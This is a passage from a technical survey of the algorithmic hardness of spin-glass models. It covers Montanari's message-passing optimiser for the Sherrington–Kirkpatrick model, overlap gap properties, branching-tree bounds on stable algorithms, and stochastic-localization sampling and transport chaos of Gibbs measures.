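In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the permitted solutions are the corners of a cube, where every coordinate is ±1. Moving from the centre along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues would push some coordinates past ±1 while others were still near zero. In *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, Montanari (2018) avoided this by slowing each coordinate as it approaches ±1.

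The algorithm fixes a large β and uses the function Φ and the Parisi measure for that temperature. These are the same for every instance, so one needs to compute them only once. For each spin, the algorithm keeps a position z_i between −1 and 1 and a field y_i. A clock t runs from 0 to q_β in small increments δ, and each increment has three parts:

1. The algorithm multiplies its previous step by the coupling matrix and subtracts a correction for having used the same matrix before. The entries u_i of the resulting vector behave like fresh, independent standard normal variables.
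2. It moves z_i by √δ · βΦ″(t, y_i) · u_i, where the primes denote derivatives in y.
3. It changes the field y_i by β√δ · u_i plus a small drift, which depends on the Parisi measure.

These rules keep z_i close to Φ′(t, y_i), which always lies between −1 and 1. The factor Φ″ slows a coordinate as it approaches either limit. At t = 1, for example, Φ″ equals 1 − z_i², so for the same u_i, a coordinate at 0.99 moves only about a fiftieth as far as one at 0.

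As on the sphere, successive steps are nearly orthogonal. Each is also partly aligned with the coupling matrix times the step before it, which is how the value increases. The total comes to

n ∫ E[βΦ″(t, Y_t)] dt,

with t running from 0 to q_β. Here E denotes an average, and Y_t is the random process that a typical field follows. At the end, the squared length of z is about q_β n, which is close to n when β is large, so most coordinates are near ±1. The algorithm then rounds them one at a time. Apart from negligible terms, H is linear in each coordinate, so moving a coordinate to either +1 or −1 does not lower the value.

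### The step that needs the gap to be absent

For this calculation to work, the steps must have the right size at every moment:

E[(βΦ″(t, Y_t))²] = 1 for all t from 0 to q_β.

The condition comes from a property of the Parisi measure. Let Γ(t) = E[Φ′(t, Y_t)²], the average squared position at time t. Because the Parisi measure minimises Parisi's formula, Γ(t) = t for every t in its support. If the support has no gap, this holds for all t up to q_β. Γ(t) changes at rate E[(βΦ″(t, Y_t))²], so differentiating Γ(t) = t gives the required step size. The same identity also shows that the algorithm's total value approaches OPT as β grows.

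If there were instead a gap between a and b, Γ(a) = a and Γ(b) = b would still hold. The steps would then have the right size on average over the gap, but not necessarily at each moment, so the value might not match Parisi's. *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses* (Huang and Sellke, 2021) notes that in such cases known algorithms reach a value that is given by an extended Parisi formula and can be below OPT.

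Lopatto's proof that there is no gap uses the same function Γ. At every point t in the support of the Parisi measure, Γ(t) = t and Γ′(t) ≤ 1. If the support had a gap from a to b, Γ would rise by exactly b − a across it, so its average slope there would be 1. Lopatto proves that inside a gap with a > 0, the slope is not constant and can only fall and then rise, with one of these phases possibly missing. The slope is therefore largest at one of the ends, where it is at most 1, so its average must be less than 1, which is a contradiction. A gap that starts at 0 is easier to exclude, because the slope would increase throughout and exceed 1 at b.

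With this proof, Montanari's theorem no longer depends on a conjecture. For any ε > 0, the algorithm finds, with high probability, a configuration whose value is at least (1 − ε) times the optimum, in time C(ε)n². The same method applies to the problem of dividing the vertices of a dense random graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. It finds a division for which the number of these edges exceeds half the total by nearly the largest possible amount.

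El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke formulated the algorithm directly at zero temperature in *Optimization of Mean-field Spin Glasses* (2020). Their version assumes that the optimal γ is strictly increasing, which Chen has since proved for this model.

Neither theorem specifies the size of C(ε). For Montanari's original version, the available bound grows like exp(C/ε⁴) for a constant C, so at ε = 0.1 the exponent is 10,000 times C. Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*, reduced the total work to order n²/ε. Their algorithm replaces the correction in the first part of each step with a construction that makes the new vector exactly normal at finite n, and it uses each product with the coupling matrix for several small time steps. The guarantee holds once n exceeds 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors and an unspecified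 constant. As in Montanari's analysis, this total excludes the work of computing Φ and γ.

For fixed ε, the algorithm runs a fixed number of rounds of message passing, so it is stable. But as ε shrinks, its output must become more sensitive to changes in the couplings, because the near-optimal configurations of even slightly different instances are almost orthogonal.

### Stable local optima

Finding a configuration with a high value is only one possible task. The 2025 paper in which Huang and Sellke strengthened the limits for satisfiability and independent sets is mainly about finding stable local optima of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. The field on spin i is

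h_i = (1/√n) · Σ_j g_ij x_j,

where j runs over all the other spins. Flipping spin i lowers the value by 2x_i h_i. In a local optimum, x_i h_i is at least 0 for every spin, so no single flip helps. In a stable local optimum, x_i h_i is at least some γ > 0 that does not shrink as n grows. (This γ is a number, unrelated to the function in Parisi's formula.) Every flip then has a definite cost.

For small enough γ, exponentially many stable local optima exist. Physicists predicted that natural dynamics never reach them, and later conjectured that no efficient algorithm does. Huang and Sellke prove this for low-degree polynomials. If the degree D grows more slowly than n, the probability of finding a stable local optimum tends to zero, and is at most (D/n)^c for some constant c > 0. The result holds even if a small fraction of the spins are allowed to violate the stability condition. By the rule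 of thumb that links degree to running time, the search should take nearly exponential time.

### A gap around the algorithm's own output

This proof, like the earlier ones, runs the algorithm on a chain of gradually changing instances. It rules out only solutions near the one the algorithm has found, as the conditional gap for number partitioning does.

Let x be a stable local optimum of one instance, and let x′ differ from x in a small fraction η of the spins. Each of these ηn spins is aligned with its field in x. Flipping them all changes their fields only slightly, because a small group of spins contributes little to the fields on its own members. Most of the flipped spins therefore point against their fields in x′.

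For x′ to be a stable local optimum of a slightly different instance, the change in the couplings has to reverse the fields on at least about half of the flipped spins. If the two instances have correlation p, the probability of this is at most about

exp[−c · ηn · γ²/(1 − p)]

for some constant c > 0. There are about exp[ηn log(1/η)] ways to choose the flipped spins. The probability is small enough to exclude all of them unless log(1/η) is at least of order γ²/(1 − p), so any new stable local optimum is either far from x or within a fraction

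η ≈ exp[−c′γ²/(1 − p)]

of it, for another constant c′. A stable algorithm cannot jump to the distant ones, so its output stays within the tiny distance.

The exponential matters because small moves could otherwise add up along the chain. If the chain has 10 segments and the output can change in at most 1% of the spins in each, the total change is at most 10%. With 20 segments, 1 − p is about half as large, so the limit per segment is the square of 1%, or 0.01%, and the total falls to 0.2%. With enough segments, the outputs at the two ends are therefore almost identical. But the last instance is so different from the first that, with probability exponentially close to 1, it has no stable local optimum near the first output, so the algorithm cannot both succeed and remain stable along the whole chain. The correlation inequality that Huang and Sellke also use for satisfiability turns this contradiction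 into a bound on the success probability for a single instance.

### Why near-optimal solutions are different

The two theorems are compatible because Montanari's algorithm does not have to produce a stable local optimum. Near-optimal configurations probably have many spins with fields close to zero, and flipping one of these spins barely changes the energy. Huang and Sellke take the continuous branching of the tree as a sign that even the best configurations are typically not stable in their sense. No one has yet proved this for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

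The objective falls steeply around a stable local optimum. Flipping a small fraction η of the spins lowers the value by at least about 2γηn, minus a smaller correction for the couplings among the flipped spins. Near-optimal configurations, by contrast, include pairs at every distance, and the value lost in moving between them can be an arbitrarily small fraction of n.

*On Marginal Stability in Low Temperature Spherical Spin Glasses* (2024) proves that, for spherical spin glasses with even interactions, the near-optimal points have almost flat directions exactly when the zero-temperature Parisi measure has no gap just below overlap 1. Huang and Sellke also prove that, without an external field, Langevin dynamics on the sphere does not reach a stable local optimum within any fixed time. A strong enough external field leaves essentially one peak, and low-temperature Langevin dynamics then climbs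 it quickly.

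## Spin glasses with interactions among three or more spins

Each coupling in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model joins two spins, and message passing gets as close to the optimum as one likes. When couplings join three or more spins, the best known algorithms fall short. The p-spin model has a coupling for every sequence of p spins, and its objective is

H(x, R) = (1/√2) · n^(−(p−1)/2) · Σ g_{i₁…i_p} x_{i₁} ⋯ x_{i_p},

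where the indices run from 1 to n and the couplings are independent standard normal variables. For p = 2 this is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, apart from negligible terms. In the Ising version every spin is +1 or −1, and in the spherical version x can be any vector of length √n. A mixed model adds up terms with different p.

The value of a single configuration has variance n/2 for every p, so the counting bound of 0.833n on the optimum also holds for every p in the Ising version. But the values of similar configurations are less correlated when p is larger. For two configurations with overlap q, the correlation is q^p. At an overlap of 0.8, where one spin in ten differs, this is 0.64 for p = 2, 0.41 for p = 4 and 0.11 for p = 10. In the limit of large p, the values become independent. The best configurations are then scattered at random over the cube, and finding a good one does not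 help to find a better one.

This weaker correlation can produce a gap in the Parisi measure. In the spherical model with p of at least 3, two near-optimal configurations typically have an overlap close to 0 or to 1, so the tree of samples branches only at the root. In the Ising model with p = 3, numerical solutions of Parisi's formula show a gap between 0 and some positive overlap. Such gaps are hard to prove for Ising spins because, as *Optimization of random high-dimensional functions* (2022) explains, the optimal function in Parisi's formula has no closed form in that case.

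### A gap between pairs of solutions

For p = 4, a short count already reveals an overlap gap. Two configurations with overlap q both have a value of at least en with probability about exp[−2e²n/(1 + q^p)]. The expected number of such pairs is therefore about

exp[n · (log 2 + h((1 − q)/2) − 2e²/(1 + q^p))],

where h is the entropy function with natural logarithms. At e = 0.82, the exponent is negative for overlaps between 0.35 and 0.58, and for the same range with a minus sign. The optimum is about 0.825n, according to Parisi's formula with a constant γ, a shortcut that overshoots by only 0.0003n at p = 3. Two configurations within 0.6% of the optimum therefore cannot have an intermediate overlap. Distant pairs do exist, since there are exponentially many nearly orthogonal configurations close to the optimum.

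The count extends to correlated instances. If the two tables of couplings have correlation s, s·q^p replaces q^p, which makes the pairs even rarer. For independent tables, s is 0 and the count excludes every overlap above 0.29. The path argument used for independent sets therefore also rules out stable algorithms that reliably reach 0.82n.

Gamarnik, Jagannath and Wein (2020), in *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits*, prove such an ensemble OGP for every even p of at least 4, for both Ising and spherical spins. They gradually turn one table Y into an independent table Y′ through the mixtures cos(τ)Y + sin(τ)Y′. The gap holds at some level below the optimum, except with exponentially small probability. The proof relies on a detailed analysis of a Parisi-type formula for pairs. According to *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022), the exact level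 at which this gap begins has no algorithmic significance.

Their theorem does not cover odd p. The simple count also excludes nothing at p = 3, because its exponent becomes negative only above 0.829n, which exceeds the optimum of 0.8132n. The evidence for a gap in the Ising model at p = 3 comes from solving Parisi's formula numerically.

For large p, counting gives much lower thresholds. Take m configurations whose pairwise overlaps are all close to some q just below 1. Once the first is fixed, there are few ways to choose the others, but if p is large enough, q^p is still close to 0 and the m values are almost independent. The exponent is then about log 2 − me², which is negative when e exceeds √(log 2)/√m. The optimum for large p is close to √(log 2)·n, so this threshold is about 1/√m of the optimum. *Shattering in the Ising Pure p-Spin Model* (2023) proves this m-OGP for correlated instances,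 for every m and all p above a size that depends on m. Kızıldağ later proved that the threshold is sharp, so such groups do exist below it. As p grows, the fraction of the optimum that this argument does not rule out for stable algorithms shrinks to zero.

### Polynomials, Langevin dynamics and circuits

Gamarnik and colleagues use the overlap gap for pairs to prove limits on three kinds of algorithm. Polynomials of degree D, one of the three, cannot reach a certain level below the optimum with a failure probability under about e^(−2D)/4. This rules out constant-degree polynomials whose failure probability is a small enough constant, but it rules out polynomials of degree proportional to n only if their failure probability is exponentially small.

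Huang and Sellke removed this condition for even p of at least 4 in the Ising model, so polynomials of any degree that grows more slowly than n succeed with probability tending to zero. They also proved that degree proportional to n is enough to get arbitrarily close to the optimum. Their polynomial approximates the average configuration under a low-temperature Gibbs measure for the objective plus a weak random field. This average is close to a corner of the cube and has a near-optimal value. Lowering the correlation between instances from 1 to 1 − c/n, for a small constant c, barely changes the measure, so the average is smooth enough for a polynomial of degree proportional to n to approximate. By the usual rule of thumb, getting near the optimum should take nearly exponential time.

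Langevin dynamics on the sphere is stable over short times. It therefore stays below the gap's level for any fixed time, except with exponentially small probability, if its starting point is chosen independently of the couplings. The theorem extends this to times up to a small multiple of log n, not to the times proportional to n mentioned in the paper's introduction. Gamarnik and colleagues conjecture that the dynamics needs exponential time.

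A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A note accompanying the paper proves that circuits of polynomial size and depth below log n/(2 log log n) cannot get close to the optimum of the p-spin model. When n is a billion, this bound is only about three.

The paper itself proves a similar bound for independent sets in sparse random graphs. Small, shallow circuits are insensitive to most of their input bits, but their output could still jump at a few steps along a long path of instances. Gamarnik and colleagues therefore prove a lemma about random walks that flip one bit of an m-bit string at a time. If a fraction x of all possible flips are bad, meaning that they make the output jump, a random walk of m steps avoids every bad flip with probability at least 2^(−xm). For sparse graphs, this bound exceeds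 the exponentially small probability that the forbidden pattern exists. In G(n, 1/2) the pattern is more likely, with probability about exp(−c log² n), so the argument fails even for constant-depth circuits.

### The value that algorithms reach

The gap for pairs proves that stable algorithms stop somewhere below the optimum, without saying where. El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke found the level that message passing reaches. For a general model with covariance function ν, the last two terms of the equation for Φ in Parisi's formula gain a factor ν″(t), and the quantity to minimise is

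P(γ) = Φ(0, 0) − ½ ∫₀¹ t ν″(t) γ(t) dt.

The minimum over non-negative functions γ that never decrease is OPT/n. If γ is allowed to decrease, the minimum is ALG/n. Enlarging the class of functions cannot raise the minimum, so ALG is at most OPT.

The restriction to non-decreasing functions comes from the link between γ and the distribution of overlaps, because the probability that an overlap is at most t cannot fall as t rises. For algorithms, El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke instead treat the choice of steps as a control problem in which the average squared position at time t must equal t. They treat γ(t) as a Lagrange multiplier for this constraint, so γ may fall as well as rise. Every choice of γ gives an upper bound on the value that an algorithm of this type can attain, and the lowest of these bounds is ALG/n.

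A small increase in γ near time t changes P at a rate of

½ ν″(t) · (Γ(t) − t),

where Γ(t) is the average squared position that Φ and γ produce. At a minimum over the larger class, this rate must be zero wherever γ is positive, so Γ(t) = t and the algorithm keeps to its schedule. At a minimum over functions that never decrease, the condition may fail inside a gap. There γ is constant, and P could be lowered further only by letting γ fall. If the tree of overlaps has no gap, the minimiser for OPT already satisfies Γ(t) = t everywhere, so it is also the minimiser for ALG and the two values agree. Huang and Sellke note that for Ising models with even interactions, ALG is below OPT exactly when there is an overlap gap.

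*Optimization of Mean-field Spin Glasses* proves that, for any fixed ε > 0, the algorithm comes within εn of ALG using a number of gradient evaluations that does not grow with n. For Ising spins, the proof assumes that some function in the larger class attains the minimum. At p = 3, *Algorithmic Thresholds in Mean Field Spin Glasses* computes ALG as 0.8004n and OPT as 0.8132n, so the algorithm reaches 98.4% of the optimum.

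On the sphere the formulas are explicit. The function that gives ALG is

γ(t) = −(d/dt) ν″(t)^(−1/2),

and ALG/n is the integral of √ν″(q) from 0 to 1, the same value that Subag's path reaches. In a pure p-spin model, this γ is proportional to t^(−p/2) for p ≥ 3. It falls all the way from 0 to 1, so the restriction in Parisi's formula matters everywhere. The integral equals √(2(p − 1)/p). For OPT, the best permitted γ is constant, and the formula reduces to

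OPT/n = min over z > 0 of √((1 + p/z) · log(1 + z)/2).

| p | ALG/n | OPT/n | ALG as a share of OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.155 | 1.172 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 1.225 | 1.269 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 1.342 | 1.510 | 88.9% |
| 100 | 1.407 | 1.931 | 72.9% |

For small p, ALG is only a few per cent below OPT. As p increases, OPT grows without limit, roughly as n·√(½ log p), but ALG never exceeds √2·n.

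### Running an algorithm on a tree of instances

In 2021, Huang and Sellke proved that a much larger class of algorithms cannot exceed ALG. They excluded neither pairs nor groups with equal overlaps, but solutions arranged as a densely branching tree. This is the branching OGP. The proof first forces an algorithm to produce such a tree:

1. It takes a tree with several levels of branching and gives each branch its own independent table of couplings.
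2. For each leaf, it adds up the tables on the route from the root, with weights that make the sum an ordinary random instance. Two leaves share the tables up to the point where their routes separate, so leaves that separate later have more strongly correlated instances.
3. It runs the algorithm on every leaf's instance. The overlap of two outputs is close to a number χ(s) that depends only on the correlation s of their instances.
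4. If the outputs lie inside the cube or sphere, it extends each of them by further branches that end at permitted configurations, at a negligible cost in value.

In a small example, the root has three branches and each of these splits into three more, giving nine leaves. Each lower branch a has a table G_a, and each upper branch ab has a table G_ab. The instance at leaf ab is √s·G_a + √(1 − s)·G_ab. Instances at two leaves on the same lower branch have correlation s, and those on different lower branches are independent. If χ(s) = 0.5 and χ(0) = 0, the algorithm produces three groups of three solutions, with overlaps of about 0.5 within each group and 0 between groups.

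The function χ is a sum of terms W_j·s^j with nonnegative coefficients W_j, so it increases continuously with s unless it is constant. One can set the overlaps at every level of the tree by choosing the correlations, without knowing anything else about the algorithm.

### An upper bound for branching trees

The proof then shows that the solutions in a suitable tree cannot all be better than ALG. For a single configuration, Guerra's method gives the upper bound P(γ)·n for every γ that never decreases. Huang and Sellke extend it to K solutions arranged in a tree, each evaluated on its own instance. Their average value is at most about

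P(κγ) · n,

where κ is a step function that depends on the tree and falls from the root towards the leaves. The more the tree branches, the faster κ can fall.

Although γ cannot decrease, the product κγ can. With enough branching, κγ can come arbitrarily close to any function in the larger class, including those that bring P down to ALG/n. So for any ε > 0, there is a tree in which the average value is at most ALG + εn with high probability. When this bound holds, at least one of the K solutions also has a value of at most ALG + εn.

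If an algorithm exceeds this level on a single instance with probability α, it does so on all K instances with probability at least α^K. Suppose two instances share a table. Given that table, the algorithm succeeds on each instance independently with some probability f, so it succeeds on both with probability f². Averaged over the table, f² is at least the square of the average of f. Repeating this step down the tree gives the bound α^K. The tree's size K depends on ε but not on n, and good trees of this shape exist only with exponentially small probability, so α must be exponentially small too.

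Simpler patterns cannot prove hardness all the way down to ALG. For spherical models without an external field in which ALG is below OPT, Huang and Sellke show that every pattern that does not contain a full binary tree of depth D still exists at some fixed margin above ALG, which depends on D. Pairs, groups with equal overlaps and the ladder-like patterns used for independent sets all leave such a margin, and only trees of unlimited depth close it. Below ALG, the known algorithms can build any such tree. The limit therefore depends on whether densely branching trees of solutions exist, even if they are rare, and not on how typical solutions cluster.

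### Algorithms inside and outside the theorem

The theorem applies to algorithms whose output is a Lipschitz function of the couplings, so changing the couplings by a distance r moves the output by at most a constant times r, where the constant does not depend on n. On almost every instance, this class includes gradient descent, approximate message passing and methods that use higher derivatives, if they run for a fixed number of steps. It also includes Langevin dynamics with suitable boundaries, run for a fixed time. The message-passing algorithm that reaches ALG belongs to this class, so ALG is the exact limit for the class. For Ising spins, this depends on the assumption about the minimum. The limits for independent sets and long satisfiability formulas are less exact.

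Subag's algorithm is not Lipschitz, because a small change in the couplings can produce a very different leading eigenvector. Huang and Sellke outline a version of the proof for a natural variant of the algorithm. This version of the proof uses a single instance and builds the tree from the algorithm's random choices.

Low-degree polynomials are a more important omission. In tensor PCA, which adds a hidden signal to the p-spin objective, message passing performs much worse than other polynomial-time methods, and polynomials of degree about log n capture those better methods. The same might be true without the signal. The original branching argument did not rule this out, and in 2025 Huang and Sellke could not combine that argument with their improved method for polynomials. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) reports that a later proof extends the branching OGP to low-degree polynomials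 in at least one setting. The 2021 theorem also covers only models with even interactions, although it allows an external field.

### Where gradient descent stops

Gradient descent run for a fixed time cannot exceed ALG, but it may stop earlier. Physicists usually compare it with a threshold value. Below this value, most points at which the gradient vanishes are saddles, from which the objective can still increase, and above it most are local maxima. For a spherical model the threshold is

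[ν′(1)² + ν(1) · (ν″(1) − ν′(1))] / (ν′(1) · √ν″(1)),

per spin. In pure p-spin models it equals ALG/n, and almost all local maxima have a value close to it.

In mixed models, the threshold differs from ALG/n. With three-spin and four-spin interactions of equal weight, so that ν(q) = (q³ + q⁴)/4, the threshold is about 1.195 and ALG/n is about 1.202. In 2026, Kent-Dobias conjectured in *New characterizations of level-set topology in mean-field complex landscapes* that gradient descent stops at the best value at which a typical configuration still belongs to a connected region that spans the whole system. An algorithm can reach ALG by following exceptional configurations in such a region, but under this conjecture gradient descent depends on the typical ones.

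Kent-Dobias tests whether typical configurations belong to a spanning region by following a random walk that starts at one of them and stays at the same value of the objective. If the walk changes direction often, it can remain trapped near its start even when a way out exists. Walks that keep their direction longer escape at better values. In the limit of very persistent walks, the calculated transition lies at the threshold for mixtures of three-spin interactions with four-spin or five-spin interactions. If the conjecture is right, gradient descent stops at the threshold in these models, slightly below ALG.

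This cannot hold for every mixture. When the two kinds of interaction involve very different numbers of spins, the threshold can lie above ALG. For example, ν(q) = 0.45q³ + 0.05q¹⁶ gives a threshold of about 1.32 and an ALG/n of about 1.28. Huang and Sellke's theorem doesn't cover this example because it requires even interactions, but if the same limit holds, gradient descent must stop before the threshold. Kent-Dobias says research on this case is ongoing.

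### Quantum algorithms

The overlap gap also limits the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA), which alternates between operations that encode the objective and operations that mix the candidate solutions. On sparse random graphs and hypergraphs with an overlap gap, QAOA cannot get close to the optimum if its number of layers is below a small multiple of log n. Goh and Müller (2026), in *The Overlap Gap Property: Separating Quantum and Quantum-Inspired Approximate Optimization Algorithms*, study a classical imitation of QAOA that replaces quantum spins with averages. They show that it is a form of approximate message passing, so it cannot pass the gap in a fixed number of steps, provided that the gap also holds for points inside the cube. QAOA itself passed the gap in simulations with 15 variables, and the number of layers it needed seemed to grow faster than any polynomial. Such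 small systems are weak evidence about large ones, especially because QAOA with enough layers solves any finite instance. Mints and Anschuetz (2026), in *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness*, study a version of Max-Cut whose solutions are quantum states, on random hypergraphs with k vertices per edge. They prove that, for any fixed fraction of the optimum, QAOA with up to a small multiple of log n layers cannot reach that fraction once k is large enough. A smaller k suffices if the number of layers is constant.

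## Sampling, and whether Gibbs measures change continuously

A sampler has to return a random solution whose distribution is close to the Gibbs measure, while a search algorithm only has to return one good solution. At low temperature, sampling is at least as hard as search, because a typical sample is nearly optimal. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, it appears to be much harder. Montanari's message-passing algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but Zhou, Shutty and colleagues (2026) note in *Gibbs Sampling in the Shattered Phase by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* that efficient samplers are known only for β below 1.

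Overlap-gap arguments do not apply directly to sampling, because a sampler does not have to reach any particular level or set of solutions. El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke (2022), in *Sampling from the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Gibbs measure via algorithmic stochastic localization*, study how the Gibbs measure changes when the instance changes slightly. If the measure changes abruptly, no algorithm whose output distribution changes gradually can match it.

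### How far a measure moves

A coupling of two distributions μ and ν is a way of drawing a pair (X, Y) so that X has distribution μ and Y has distribution ν. The normalised transport distance W(μ, ν) uses the coupling that keeps the pair closest together:

W(μ, ν)² = min over couplings of E‖X − Y‖²/n.

For strings of signs, ‖X − Y‖²/n is four times the fraction of positions in which X and Y differ. A transport distance of 0.2 therefore means that the best coupling changes 1% of the positions on average. Errors in a vanishing fraction of the positions have a vanishing effect on this distance. Total variation distance, which is normally used for Markov chains, is much stricter. If Y is always X with its first sign reversed, the total variation distance can reach its maximum, while the transport distance is at most 2/√n.

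To change an instance slightly, let A be the table of couplings, A′ an independent copy, and

A_s = √(1 − s²)·A + s·A′.

Each A_s has the same distribution as A, and s measures the size of the change. The Gibbs measure is continuous in the instance if W(μ_A, μ_{A_s}) tends to zero as n tends to infinity and then s tends to zero. In the opposite case, called transport disorder chaos, the expected distance stays above a positive constant however small s is. Continuity in temperature is defined the same way, but with a small change in β instead of A. The order of the limits matters because for any fixed n the Gibbs measure is a smooth function of the couplings and of β. A sampler is stable if its output distribution is continuous in the same sense.

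An older notion, overlap chaos, means that independent samples from μ_A and μ_{A_s} have overlap close to zero for every fixed s > 0. This can happen even when the Gibbs measure doesn't change at all. At β = 0 the Gibbs measure is uniform for every instance, but two independent uniform strings have a typical overlap of only about 0.03 for n = 1000, so the uniform measure has overlap chaos. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has overlap chaos at every temperature, including those at which its Gibbs measure is continuous. The transport distance avoids this problem because it is computed by pairing the samples as closely as possible instead of drawing them independently.

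### Sampling by stochastic localization

Glauber dynamics, the standard sampler, repeatedly picks a spin and redraws it from its distribution given all the others. For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, several groups had proved that it works in about n log n steps for β below 1/4. El Alaoui and colleagues reached β below 1/2 with a different method, which they later recognised as equivalent to the denoising diffusions used in machine learning.

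Suppose that x is a hidden sample from the Gibbs measure μ and that we observe

y(t) = t·x + B(t),

where B is Brownian motion. The signal grows like t and the noise only like √t, so y(t) eventually reveals x. By Bayes' rule, given y(t) = y, the hidden x follows the tilted measure, which is proportional to e^⟨y,x⟩ μ(x). Let m(y) be its mean. One can generate the process y(t) without knowing x, by starting at zero and repeating

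y ← y + m(y)·δ + √δ·w,

where δ is a small time step and w a fresh vector of standard normal numbers. For a single unbiased spin, m(y) = tanh y. At y = 0 the mean is 0 and the spin is undecided. Once noise has carried y to 3, the mean is 0.995 and the drift keeps pushing y upwards, so the spin is almost certain to end at +1. In the full model, the distribution of the mean at time T lies within transport distance 1/√T of the Gibbs measure, so T = 100 gives an error of at most 0.1.

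The difficult part is computing m(y) for n interacting spins. The sampler does this by approximate message passing:

m^k = tanh(z^k), z^(k+1) = βA·m^k + y − b_k·m^(k−1).

The last term corrects for earlier uses of A, as in Montanari's optimisation algorithm. A few steps of gradient descent then keep small errors in y from growing between time steps. At the end, the sampler randomly rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 with the right mean. For a fixed accuracy, the number of steps does not depend on n, so the total work is of order n².

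The proof that message passing finds the right mean uses a second method of generating the instance, which picks a configuration x₀ at random and sets A = βx₀x₀ᵀ/n + noise. For β below 1, any event whose probability tends to zero under one method also has probability tending to zero under the other. Under the second method, the mean m(y) is the best estimate of the hidden x₀ from A and y, and the accuracy of message passing on such estimation problems is known exactly.

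The restriction to β below 1/2 comes from the gradient step, which requires a certain function to be convex. The largest eigenvalue of A is about 2, so the function is convex whenever 1 − 2β > 0. Michael Celentano later proved that the same sampler works for all β below 1.

*Sampling from Mean-Field Gibbs Measures via Diffusion Processes* (El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke, 2023) extends the method to interactions among three or more spins. For the pure p-spin model with large p, its proof covers β up to order 1/(p√log p). This improves on the order 1/√(p³ log p) previously proved for Glauber dynamics but is far below √(log p/p), where physicists expect sampling to become slow. Better proofs for this method could cover only part of the remaining range, because once β exceeds order 1/√p, the tilted measure goes through a phase transition at some time t, and message passing can then return the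 wrong mean.

### Continuity above the critical temperature, chaos below it

The sampler also yields a theorem about the Gibbs measure. With its parameters fixed, it performs a fixed number of operations, each of which changes its result by at most a constant times the change in its input. Two runs on A and A_s with the same random numbers therefore end close together when s is small. If μ^alg denotes the output distribution, the triangle inequality gives

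W(μ_A, μ_{A_s}) ≤ W(μ_A, μ_A^alg) + W(μ_A^alg, μ_{A_s}^alg) + W(μ_{A_s}^alg, μ_{A_s}).

The outer terms can be made arbitrarily small, and the middle term goes to zero as s does. The Gibbs measure is therefore continuous in the instance wherever the sampler works. This continuity is a property of the measure itself, although the proof uses an algorithm. With Celentano's extension, the result holds for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at every β below 1.

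Above β = 1 the measure is chaotic. The proof compares two averages of the absolute overlap |⟨x, y⟩|/n. When x and y are independent samples from μ_A and μ_{A_s}, the average tends to zero for every fixed s > 0, by a theorem of Sourav Chatterjee. When both are drawn independently from μ_A, it stays positive, because the Parisi measure no longer puts all its weight on 0. Replacing one μ_A with μ_{A_s} changes the average by at most the transport distance between them, so W(μ_A, μ_{A_s}) is at least the difference between the two averages.

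Recent results on the Parisi measure let us quantify this. At β = 10, Chen's bounds show that the largest overlap q_β is at least 0.98, and Lopatto proved that two samples have that overlap with probability above 41%. This makes the mean squared overlap at least 0.41 × 0.98² ≈ 0.39, and the mean absolute overlap is at least as large. Any change in the couplings, however small, therefore moves the Gibbs measure at β = 10 by a transport distance of at least 0.39 in large instances. Even under the best pairing of samples from the two measures, almost 4% of the spins differ on average.

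The triangle inequality now rules out stable samplers, because if a stable algorithm sampled accurately from both measures, all three terms on the right would be small, while the left side is not. El Alaoui and colleagues conclude that no stable algorithm samples from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at any β above 1, even if it is allowed to get a vanishing fraction of the spins wrong.

### Shattered measures

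Let β_c be the largest β at which two independent samples from the Gibbs measure are still almost orthogonal. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, β_c = 1, and chaos starts there. For pure models with p ≥ 3, physicists predict that sampling becomes hard at a smaller value, β_d. Between β_d and β_c, they expect the Gibbs measure to shatter, meaning that it has exponentially many clusters that lie far apart and together carry all but an exponentially small part of the measure. Each cluster has a small diameter and an exponentially small probability. Shattering does not show up in the Parisi measure, because two samples almost always fall into different clusters and still have an overlap close to zero.

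For spherical models, both values have explicit formulas. With values of H scaled to variance n/2, as before, they give the following inverse temperatures. (The papers on sampling from p-spin models use variance n, which divides every β by √2.)

| p | β_d, predicted onset of shattering | β_c |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 3.57 |

As p grows, β_d approaches 2.33 and β_c increases without limit. *Shattering in Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* (El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke, 2023) proves that for large enough p the measure shatters from some constant β up to β_c. On a sphere rescaled to radius 1, the clusters are spherical caps with diameters of order 1/√(βp), separated by distances of order 1/√p.

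Shattering traps Langevin dynamics even when started from an exact sample from the Gibbs measure. The dynamics keeps a high overlap with its starting point for a time exponential in n, whereas an independent sample would be almost orthogonal to that point.

It also causes transport disorder chaos. A rough calculation shows how small a change in the instance is enough. Suppose the new instance has correlation 1 − ε with the old one. Apart from a negligible rescaling, its objective is H + √(2ε)·H′, where H′ is an independent copy of H. The added term multiplies each cluster's weight by e^(β√(2ε)H′), whose exponent has variance β²εn. These factors are almost independent for clusters that are almost orthogonal. At ε = 1/(β²n) the exponent has standard deviation 1, and about 38% of the probability must move from clusters that lost weight to clusters that gained it. For β = 3 and n = 1,000,000,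 this happens at a correlation of 0.9999999. El Alaoui and colleagues prove chaos for every ε of order 1/n or larger. If ε is much smaller than 1/n, the two instances' Gibbs measures are close even in total variation.

For models with even interactions, the general theorem of El Alaoui and colleagues therefore shows that stable samplers fail if either β exceeds β_c or the measure shatters.

### The surroundings of a typical sample

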